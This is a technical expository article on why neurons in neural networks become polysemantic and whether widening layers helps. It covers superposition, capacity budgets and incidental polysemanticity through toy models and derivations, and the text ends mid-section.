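# Network Width and Polysemantic Neurons

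## Neurons, features and the ways one neuron comes to carry several

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as photographs of cats and photographs of cars. Researchers have found such neurons in image classifiers and language models. They interfere with the most direct way of explaining a network, which is to work out what each neuron does and then infer the network's procedure from the connections between neurons. A layer with enough neurons could have a separate one for every feature of the input. Whether widening a layer actually makes its neurons less polysemantic depends on why they became polysemantic, which can happen for more than one reason.

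### Layers, width and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W of learned weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of h is one neuron, and the number of entries, m, is the width of the layer. In a convolutional network, which slides the same weights across an image, one channel counts as one neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, likewise uses "neuron" only for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinear function. Language models also contain long lists of numbers produced by purely linear steps, but those entries do not count as neurons.

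A feature is harder to define than a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, would exclude any chemical structure that a protein-folding network may rely on but nobody has named yet. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. This definition is unsuitable for studying width because it makes widening a cure for polysemantic neurons by definition. It is safer to define a feature as a property of the input that lowers the training error when the network represents it, and to leave open how the neurons represent it.

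The letter n stands for the number of features. In toy experiments, the experimenters know n because they build each input from n separate numbers and call each one a feature. Nobody has a list of all the features in photographs or text, so nobody can say for certain whether a given layer of a real network has ample width, meaning at least as many neurons as features.

### One neuron, unrelated meanings

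*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether these share some subtle visual property, researchers can adjust an artificial image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and then examine the result. For this unit, the method produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows another InceptionV1 unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

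Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which triggers count as "unrelated". A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons has several triggers but arguably one meaning, cutlery. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls such a neuron "faceted" and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that fire for things as different as dice and poetry, but concedes that the line between the two is currently subjective. Any count of polysemantic neurons in a real network is therefore partly subjective too.

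Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because they make its weights ambiguous. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider these individually. A weight between two monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature each, has only one interpretation, that the first feature is evidence for or against the second.

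### Three small layers with mixed neurons

Small weight matrices can show the different ways a neuron comes to carry several features. In each matrix below, a row is a neuron and a column is a feature. Column w_i is the direction of feature i, meaning the pattern of activity it produces across the neurons. A feature is neuron-aligned if its column has a single nonzero entry, and a neuron is mixed if its row has more than one. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples follow the usual toy models, in which the hidden values h = Wx may be negative and the network applies the ReLU only when it reads the features back out as ReLU(Wᵀh). In the clean case, each feature has its own neuron and W is the identity matrix.

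**Crowded.** Two features fit into two neurons, so crowding needs a third feature:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The three directions point 120° apart in a plane. Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. This is superposition: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Overlap has a price, which shows up when the network reads feature i by projecting h onto its direction:

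$$w_i^\top h = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other feature whose direction overlaps.

With only feature 1 present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is exact. With features 1 and 2 both present, each is read out at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no features are present. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show that recovery can be exact on some inputs and impossible on others. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on which inputs occur. It works well when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they then rarely appear together.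 If each of two independent features appears in one input out of a hundred, both appear in only one out of ten thousand.

Interference can help a network as well as cause errors. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words found in passages of internet text. They found that features which tend to occur together can improve each other's reconstruction. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". Unrelated features, the ones that make a neuron polysemantic, get no such benefit.

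**Rotated.** Here there are two features and two neurons, and the directions have turned 45° away from the neuron axes:

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are still orthogonal (w₁ᵀw₂ = 0). The features therefore don't interfere, and rotating the axes back recovers the clean layer exactly. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this case alongside overlapping directions as another cause of polysemantic neurons, but studies only overlap.

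Rotation may even be useful for a network's computation. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that must output the product of two inputs x and y. The product equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a natural solution uses neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. Whether these neurons look mixed depends on whether we take the features to be x and y or their sum and difference.

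**Doubled up, with an idle neuron.** The last matrix again has room for both features and does not use it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Feature 1 drives neuron 1 up, feature 2 drives it down, and neuron 2 does nothing. If only one feature is present, the sign of neuron 1 identifies it, and the readout is exact. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network recovers neither. The research report *Incidental polysemanticity* studies such layers with training inputs that contain one feature at a time. The cancellation therefore never happens in training, and the layer fits the data as well as one that gives each feature its own neuron.

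Both features in this layer are neuron-aligned, which shows that alignment does not make a neuron monosemantic. Features can also share a neuron without having opposite signs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical example in which neurons each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Since a text is rarely both, later layers could tell which feature fired from the context, which the network represents elsewhere.

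### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

People often use "polysemantic" and "superposition" as if they were one word. Superposition does imply mixed neurons, by a counting argument. Every feature that the layer represents must move at least one neuron, and if each neuron answered to only one feature, the layer could represent at most m of them. With n greater than m, at least one neuron has to answer to two. (Strictly, the count shows that the neuron carries two features. That they are unrelated is a further fact about the data, though with many features and no reason for related ones to pair off it is the likely result.)

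Mixed neurons do not imply superposition, since the rotated and the doubled-up layers have mixed neurons but only as many features as neurons. A researcher can observe a mixed neuron by studying that neuron alone, but establishing superposition requires showing that the whole layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Formal definitions blur this a little. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer exhibits superposition when the matrix WᵀW is not invertible. For the doubled-up layer this matrix is

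$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is zero for the doubled-up layer, so the layer qualifies even though one neuron is unused. The two conditions that Prieto and colleagues set, overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers every feature to a given tolerance, can also hold when there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues notice this and add a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension. For sparse features, it is 3/2 in the crowded layer and exactly 1 in the doubled-up layer. The count matters for questions about width because a layer with more features (n) than neurons (m) must mix them, while a layer with an idle neuron mixes them without having to.

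### Why the neuron axes are special

A network with linear hidden values has no reason to prefer the clean layer to the rotated one. Elhage and colleagues show this by multiplying W by any rotation O. The readout then depends on (OW)ᵀ(OW), which equals WᵀW, so the rotation doesn't change the network's behaviour. Asking whether single neurons have clean meanings is pointless in such a layer, because the choice of axes is arbitrary.

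Once the layer applies a nonlinear function to its hidden values, the choice between the clean and rotated versions is no longer arbitrary. Suppose the rotated layer applies a ReLU to h. An input with both features at strength 1 gives Wx = (0, √2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. An input with feature 2 alone at strength 2 gives (−√2, √2), which becomes (0, √2) after the ReLU, so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart. The clean layer loses no information on these inputs. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, many of its neurons became dedicated to a single feature.

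A penalty on activations can have the same effect without any hidden ReLU. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of h. A feature of strength 1 that lies along a neuron's axis adds 1 to this sum, while the same feature at 45° between two neurons' axes adds 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41. The sum of squared values would be 1 in both cases, so a penalty on it would favour neither direction. *Incidental polysemanticity* has no hidden ReLU and uses an L1 penalty, partly so that it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

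Experiments on larger networks also show that the axes matter. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the usual activation functions with ones that single out other directions, and the activations clustered around those directions instead. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that randomly rotating a trained network's hidden activations raises its error sharply.

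This incentive does not guarantee that training will align neurons with features, though. The ReLU confuses inputs in the rotated layer only when both features are present. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, the misalignment adds to the loss on only about one input in ten thousand, and that faint signal competes with noise and with everything else that training adjusts. Sparsity reduces the loss from sharing neurons when there are more features than neurons, but it also weakens the pressure towards one feature per neuron when there are enough neurons for all of them.

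### What more neurons could change

Adding a third neuron to the crowded layer lets each of its three features have its own neuron, though training may not find that arrangement. The rotated layer already had as many neurons as features, and adding a third row of zeros leaves its neurons as mixed as before. The doubled-up layer already had a spare neuron, so more could help only indirectly, by making two features less likely to settle on the same neuron.

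So which of the three does added width remove in networks that people actually train? Researchers hold three views, and they are not exclusive.

- The classic view, which Scherlis and colleagues develop by treating a layer's dimensions as a budget and each feature's share as its capacity, is that features share neurons because there are too few, so that enough added width should end the sharing.
- *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the incidental mechanism, adds a second origin: random initial weights sometimes give two features the same strongest neuron (a collision), and training can then preserve the overlap even when neurons are plentiful.
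- Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, report that individual neurons in wide networks do not learn interpretable features while groups of neurons do, which suggests that widening a layer could make its single neurons harder to read.

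## First view: neurons are shared because there are too few

The classic view of polysemantic neurons starts from the previous section's counting argument that a layer representing more features than it has neurons must mix some of those features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both repeat this argument.

A shortage of neurons does not fully explain why neurons are shared. A layer with 50 neurons for 100 features could represent 50 features cleanly and ignore the other 50, and then none of its neurons would be mixed. The classic view therefore also needs a reason why training would produce a layer that represents more features than it has neurons. Results from small artificial networks provide such a reason, which depends on how rare the features are.

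### Why sharing can lower the loss

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze n feature values through a layer of width m and recover them on the other side. Each value x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where b is a learned constant for each output. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, and each feature's error counts in proportion to an importance I_i. Importance stands for how much a feature matters to a real task. A detector for floppy ears matters a lot to a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

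If we remove the ReLU, sharing never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j^\top w_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the layer represents more features. The second sum is the loss from interference. In a linear network, this loss always cancels the gain from representing an extra feature, so the best linear network represents the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest, however sparse the inputs are.

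The ReLU changes the second sum. On inputs with a single feature, it sets negative overlap to zero, as in the crowded layer of the previous section, so this overlap adds no error. A negative b_j can also remove small positive overlaps.

Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A layer that stores only feature 1 and always outputs 0 for feature 2 has a squared error of 1 whenever feature 2 is present, so its average error is p. A layer that stores the two features with opposite signs makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It then outputs 0 for both, so its average error is 2p². Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If the first layer instead outputs feature 2's average value, its error drops to p(1 − p), and sharing gives a lower error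 when p is below one third. At p = 0.01, the shared layer's error is about fifty times smaller.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in training. With 20 features, five dimensions and steadily decreasing importances, a network trained on dense inputs kept only the five most important features. Networks trained on sparser inputs began to pack the less important features into pairs with opposite directions, and on very sparse inputs all the features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern, rescaled.

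### Ten features and five neurons

Because individual axes have no special meaning in a linear hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a second ReLU, h = ReLU(Wx), on ten features and five neurons. They set the features' importances to 0.75, 0.75², 0.75³ and so on, and varied only how often the features appeared.

| Chance that a given feature is present | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons carry | Features represented |
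|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | (none left) | 5 |
| about 20–50% | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature has its own pair of neurons | 10 |

In every row, the layer has five neurons for ten features. In the top row, all the neurons are clean, but only because the layer ignores half of the features. In the bottom row, all the neurons are mixed and the layer represents every feature, because five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The shortage of neurons makes mixing possible, but mixing is only worthwhile when the features are sparse.

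Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss, so the table shows the best networks rather than typical ones. They also point out that a weakness of the task is that copying the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU. Training therefore tends to find weights that avoid the ReLU's effect, for instance by using positive constants that keep every neuron in its linear range.

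They fixed this by training the network to output the absolute value of every feature, a task that does need the ReLU. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two neurons per feature to do this without sharing neurons between features. With three features and six neurons, training produced exactly that layout, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. With 100 features and 40 neurons, there are only enough neurons to handle 20 features this way. All 40 neurons were monosemantic when every feature was always present and when each feature appeared 30% of the time. A few slightly mixed neurons appeared at 10%, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

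In between, the same layer contained both clean and mixed neurons, and the clean ones mostly represented the most important features. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron looks clean if you examine only the inputs that activate it most strongly, because the other features appear only at weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

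In the image classifier InceptionV1, the fraction of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and later layers detect things that appear in images less often than edges do. This fits the toy models, but many other things change with depth, so it is weak evidence that sparsity causes polysemanticity.

### Capacity as a budget

The toy models show that features share. Scherlis and colleagues wanted to know how much of a dimension each feature should get. They define the capacity of feature i as

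$$C_i = \frac{(w_i^\top w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including i. If w_i is at right angles to every other direction, only the j = i term is nonzero, so C_i = 1. Any overlap with another direction increases the denominator and lowers C_i. If the layer does not represent feature i, then w_i = 0 and its capacity is set to 0 by convention. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, C_i equals the squared correlation between the feature and its readout w_iᵀh.

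In the crowded layer from the previous section, which has three directions 120° apart, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the total is 2. In the rotated layer, both features have capacity 1, and the total is again 2. In the doubled-up layer, each feature has capacity ½, and the total is only 1 because one neuron does nothing.

No layer of width m can have a total above m. To see why, write G for the matrix WᵀW, whose entry G_ij is w_iᵀw_j, and write g_i for its i-th column. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the space spanned by G's columns, and let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since g_i already lies in that space, G_ii = e_iᵀg_i = (Pe_i)ᵀg_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

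$$G_{ii}^2 \;\le\; \lVert Pe_i\rVert^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 \;=\; P_{ii}\sum_j G_{ij}^2$$

Dividing by the last sum gives C_i ≤ P_ii. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which here is the rank of W and so at most m. Hence

$$\sum_i C_i \le m$$

Scherlis and colleagues also prove a converse. If a layer of m neurons has at least as many features as neurons, then for any list of feature capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m, some weight matrix produces those capacities. So the layer can divide its m units of capacity among the features in any way that gives no feature more than one unit.

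### Why a feature gets a full dimension, nothing or a share

Suppose that extra capacity never raises the loss. The best layer then spends its whole budget, and what remains is to find the split that minimizes the loss L. This is a standard problem in constrained optimization. The solution involves a single number μ (a Lagrange multiplier), which works like a price per unit of capacity:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le \mu & \text{if } C_i = 0\\ = \mu & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1\\ \ge \mu & \text{if } C_i = 1\end{cases}$$

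The left side is the loss reduction per unit of capacity when feature i gets slightly more. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for all partly represented features, because otherwise moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the layer. A feature gets no capacity if its rate is below μ even at zero capacity, and a whole dimension if its rate is still above μ at a full dimension.

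Whether superposition occurs depends on how the value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, a feature's first small share of capacity is worth the most, so it can be better to divide capacity among several features. With increasing returns, half a dimension is worth less than half as much as a full one, so every feature gets a capacity of either 0 or 1 and superposition never occurs.

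Scherlis and colleagues worked out when each case applies by solving a model completely. The target is a single number, y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares its input, and the network outputs the sum of all the neurons plus a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The relevant property of their distribution is its kurtosis κ, the average of x_i⁴, which is high if a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has κ = 3. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and then uniform on an interval centered on zero, κ = 1.8/p, so rarer features have higher kurtosis. Such a feature has κ = 3 if it is present 60% of the time and κ = 11 if it is present about 16% of the time.

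Write ℓ_i for the squared length of w_i. The expected loss is

$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i(\ell_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i^\top w_j)^2$$

The first sum is the error in the weight on each x_i². The second comes from products x_i x_j that appear in the output but not in the target. High kurtosis makes the first sum count for more, so it becomes worth accepting some unwanted products to represent more features.

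By the definition of capacity, feature i's share of the second sum is 2ℓ_i²(1/C_i − 1). The loss is therefore a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and we can pick the best length ℓ_i for each capacity. At that length,

$$\frac{\ell_i}{C_i} = \frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i+2}$$

and the value of a little more capacity is twice the square of this ratio. The formula contains the whole role of kurtosis. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i and returns diminish. If κ is below 3, the denominator shrinks and returns increase. At exactly 3 the ratio equals v_i at every capacity.

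For κ above 3, all partly represented features have the same ratio, which we can call λ (so the price μ is 2λ²). Solving for the capacity gives

$$C_i = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa-3}$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The value of λ follows from the condition that the capacities add up to m. Features with importance above λ get a full dimension, features below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. As features get sparser the lower limit falls, so more of them share.

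Scherlis and colleagues drew this as a phase diagram, a map of the best outcome for each combination of importance and kurtosis. They used three neurons and six features, five with importance 1 and a sixth whose importance varied. At κ = 11, their formulas imply that the best layer ignores the sixth feature if its importance is below 0.29, gives it a full dimension above 1.92, and makes it share in between. For κ of 3 or less, the feature never shares, and it jumps from ignored to fully represented as its importance passes 1. Networks they trained reproduced the shape of the map, and so did networks with ReLU or GeLU neurons (GeLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU).

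In the map for Elhage and colleagues' compression task, by contrast, with six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. So the most important features in these models often get a dimension to themselves, but not always.

### Four features at four widths

A small example shows what the theory implies for widening. For four features with importances 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and kurtosis 11, the formula becomes C = 1.25 v/λ − 0.25, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

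At width 1 the capacities have to add up to 1, and λ = 5 achieves this. The first feature gets 1.25 × 4/5 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.25. The third comes out at exactly 0, and the fourth would be negative, so it also gets 0. The other widths work in the same way:

| Width m | λ | v = 4 | v = 2 | v = 1 | v = 0.5 | Lowest loss | Lowest loss without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
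| 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 8.75 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| 4 | at most 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the loss of a layer that gives the m most important features a dimension each and ignores the others. Sharing gives a lower loss than this at every width below four, but no improvement at width four.

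In this example, each added neuron lets one feature move out of the shared dimension and, until the features run out, brings in another that the layer previously ignored. The two most important features share a dimension at width 1, the middle two at width 2, and the two least important at width 3. The layer therefore represents two features at width 1, three at width 2 and all four at width 3. But someone who looked only for mixed neurons would find one at each of these widths, and might conclude that width made no difference. At width 4, no features share a dimension.

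With a kurtosis of 3 or less, the same four features would never share neurons. The best layer would represent one feature at width 1, two at width 2 and so on.

### Ample width and the features still waiting

The scarcity view predicts that sharing ends when the width reaches the number of useful features. Below that number, widening the layer may not reduce sharing, because new neurons can go to features that the layer had been ignoring. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They report that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned, as long as features far outnumber dimensions. Each learned feature then has the same small share of a dimension as before. In the quadratic model, by contrast, equally important sparse features all get the same capacity m/n, which rises steadily as the layer widens.

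Real data may contain a very long tail of ever less important features. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, analyse that case with a related budget model, which they built to explain why some neurons recur in separately trained networks. They rank features by importance and let importance fall as rank^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which measures how far it dominates the neuron that represents it best. The benefit of isolation grows as log(1 + s), so returns diminish, and the sum of all the scores can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of neurons. The best allocation is

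$$s(r) = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows only as m^(1/β). With β = 2, a layer needs four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. Widening gives more clean neurons in absolute terms, but they make up a shrinking share of the layer.

The quadratic model gives a different result when feature importances have a long tail. At κ = 11, the layer ignores features below one importance threshold and gives a full dimension to features above another, and the lower threshold is always one fifth of the higher one. If importances fall as 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, about 72% of the dimensions therefore go to fully represented features at any large width. The two models differ because a feature's capacity cannot exceed 1, while its isolation score has no upper limit, so features that are already clean keep taking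 part of the budget as the layer grows.

I would not put much weight on either percentage, since both depend on the details of an artificial loss.

Both models also assume that there are always more features to represent, however wide the network is, and Dravid and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If it holds, no network is wide enough to give every feature its own neuron, and the scarcity view gives no reason to expect mixed neurons to disappear. Elhage and colleagues list as an open question whether superposition should go away with enough scale.

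### An optimum is not a trained network

The capacity theory describes the best allocation, but training may not find it, a distinction Shi and colleagues make about the quadratic model. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that training often got stuck in an arrangement with a higher loss than the best one, so they had to fit each network several times. Larger toy networks seem to behave more regularly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeated several settings with ten random seeds each, and the final losses differed too little to show on a plot. But different weight matrices can have the same loss, so this doesn't show that the neurons were the same.

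Trained layers don't always use all their available capacity. In small networks with eight neurons, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) measured average total capacities from 1.9 on the smallest task to 7.7 on the largest.

The quadratic model also shows that the loss pushes sparse features apart only weakly. The interference sum has weight 2, and the sum for representing features has weight κ − 1. For features that appear in one input out of a hundred, κ is 180, so interference gets about 1% as much weight. In a layer with ample width, the best allocation still gives each feature a full dimension, but separating two features that start out overlapping reduces the loss only slightly.

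There is a second gap, between dimensions and neurons. The output of the quadratic model is

$$\sum_a (W_a x)^2 + b = x^\top W^\top W x + b$$

where W_a is the row of weights for neuron a. This depends on W only through WᵀW, so rotating the hidden layer changes nothing, even though every neuron applies a nonlinear function. The sum treats all neurons alike, and that removes whatever preference for the neuron axes the squaring might have created.

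In the four-feature example at width 4, the optimum requires four directions at right angles with squared lengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. One solution puts each direction on its own neuron. Rotating the first two neurons by 45° makes both respond to features 1 and 2, with weights of about 1.4 and 1 in absolute value. All four capacities are still 1 and the loss is still 0, but two of the four neurons are now polysemantic.

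So the capacity theory can predict when features stop sharing dimensions, but not when they stop sharing neurons. To explain that, the scarcity view also needs the argument that a ReLU favours features that line up with neurons. The toy networks with a hidden ReLU support this combination, but almost all of them had too few neurons for their features. The exception is the absolute-value network, which had six neurons for three features. After training, each of its neurons responded to only one feature, but three features are too few to show how often two would end up sharing a neuron in a larger layer.

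## Second view: neurons are shared by chance even when there are enough

The capacity theory leaves open how many features share neurons in a layer that has room for all of them. *Incidental polysemanticity*, which Victor Lecomte and three colleagues posted in November 2023, answers this for a small artificial network. With exactly as many neurons as features, about a quarter of the neurons become mixed. Widening the layer reduces the number of mixed neurons only in inverse proportion to the width.

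Before training, the weights are random, so every neuron responds slightly to every feature. For each feature, one neuron happens to respond most strongly. If training amplifies existing responses and favours sparse activations, this neuron ends up representing the feature by itself. But the neuron that responds most strongly to dogs at the start may also respond most strongly to airplanes, and then training can amplify both responses.

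### An autoencoder that sees one feature at a time

The network resembles the compression network of Elhage and colleagues without its constants b:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h)$$

Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The width m is at least the number of features n, so no feature needs to share a neuron. The weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of order 1/√m, so the starting length of each feature direction does not depend on the width. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ on the activations.

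If only feature i is present, the hidden activity h is simply its direction w_i. Output i then equals ‖w_i‖², and every other output j equals ReLU(w_iᵀw_j). Summing over the n possible inputs gives the loss

$$L = \sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top w_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights.

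Perfect reconstruction requires every direction to have length 1 and no two directions to have a positive overlap. One solution gives each feature its own neuron. Another puts two features with opposite signs on the same neuron, as in the doubled-up layer, and leaves at least half the neurons idle. Any mixture of the two solutions also works. Three features cannot share a neuron this way, because two of them would have the same sign.

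All these layouts have the same loss, including the penalty, because each feature has a single weight of size 1. Switching from a mixed layout to the clean one therefore doesn't lower the loss. The L1 penalty even hinders the switch, because moving one of two paired features to an idle neuron means rotating its direction through 45°, where the penalty is highest. The loss has to rise by about 0.41λ before it can fall back to where it started.

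### Why one neuron wins

Gradient descent changes each feature direction according to

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \underbrace{(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,w_i}_{\text{feature benefit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top w_j)\,w_j}_{\text{interference}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)}_{\text{regularization}}$$

Here t is training time, rescaled along with λ to absorb some factors of 4. Feature benefit lengthens a direction until its length is 1. Interference pushes apart directions that have a positive overlap. Regularization pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength.

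Leave interference aside for now and consider w_ik, the weight of feature i on neuron k. Feature benefit increases it in proportion to its size, while regularization decreases it by a fixed amount. The two balance at the threshold

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

so that the size of a nonzero weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt} = (1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,\big(|w_{ik}|-\theta\big)$$

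Weights above the threshold grow and weights below it shrink to zero. The weights start at around 1/√m, so λ has to be smaller than that or the penalty would shrink them all to zero immediately.

The threshold also moves. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons and λ is 0.1. Its squared length is 0.77, so the threshold is 0.1/0.23, or about 0.43. The first two weights grow and the third shrinks. As the first two grow, the direction gets longer and the threshold soon rises past 0.5, so the second weight starts to shrink too. In the end only the first weight remains, at about 0.95 rather than 1 because the penalty still shrinks it slightly.

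The first weight was certain to remain the largest because, under the rate equation, the difference in size between any two surviving weights grows in proportion to itself, which preserves their order. Without interference, the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature always ends up representing it.

### How long the contest lasts

The sum of absolute weights shows how far the contest has gone. A direction of length 1 that is spread evenly over m′ neurons has weights of size 1/√m′, and these add up to √m′. Write a for this sum. The squared length of a direction changes at the rate 2[(1 − ‖w_i‖²)‖w_i‖² − λa], and it quickly settles near the point where the two terms cancel. As the length is then close to 1, this gives 1 − ‖w_i‖² ≈ λa. Adding up the rates of change of the m′ surviving weights gives

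$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,a - \lambda m' \;\approx\; -\lambda\,(m'-a^2)$$

For a direction of length 1, a² is never more than m′, and it equals m′ only if all the surviving weights have the same size. Suppose the survivors stay about equally uneven throughout, so that m′ = c·a² for some constant c above 1. The equation then has the solution

$$\frac{1}{a(t)} = \frac{1}{a(0)} + (c-1)\,\lambda t$$

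The sum starts at a value a(0) of order √m, so it barely changes until a time of order 1/(λ√m). It then falls as 1/(λt) and reaches 1 at a time of order 1/λ, when a single neuron is left. *Incidental polysemanticity* proves these three stages, up to constant factors, from assumptions about how the initial weights are distributed. The proof covers only feature benefit and regularization, not interference.

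The researchers simulated this simplified version with 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001. By the formula, each feature stays spread over most of the layer until about time 300, then narrows to about 10,000 neurons at time 1,000, about 100 at time 10,000, and one at time 100,000. The drop from about 100 neurons to one therefore takes nine tenths of the training time.

### When two features meet on one neuron

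Which collisions last depends on interference, which is weak early in training if the layer is wide enough. The overlap of two random directions is of order 1/√m, so the total interference from the other features is of order n/m, while feature benefit is of order 1. The two are comparable at m = n, and interference is clearly weaker only when m is several times n. The small positive overlaps also fade quickly, because interference on w_i and on w_j both reduce w_iᵀw_j in proportion to its size.

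Later, each feature has only a few nonzero weights left. If features i and j share just one neuron k, their overlap is w_ik·w_jk, and what happens next depends on the signs of these two weights.

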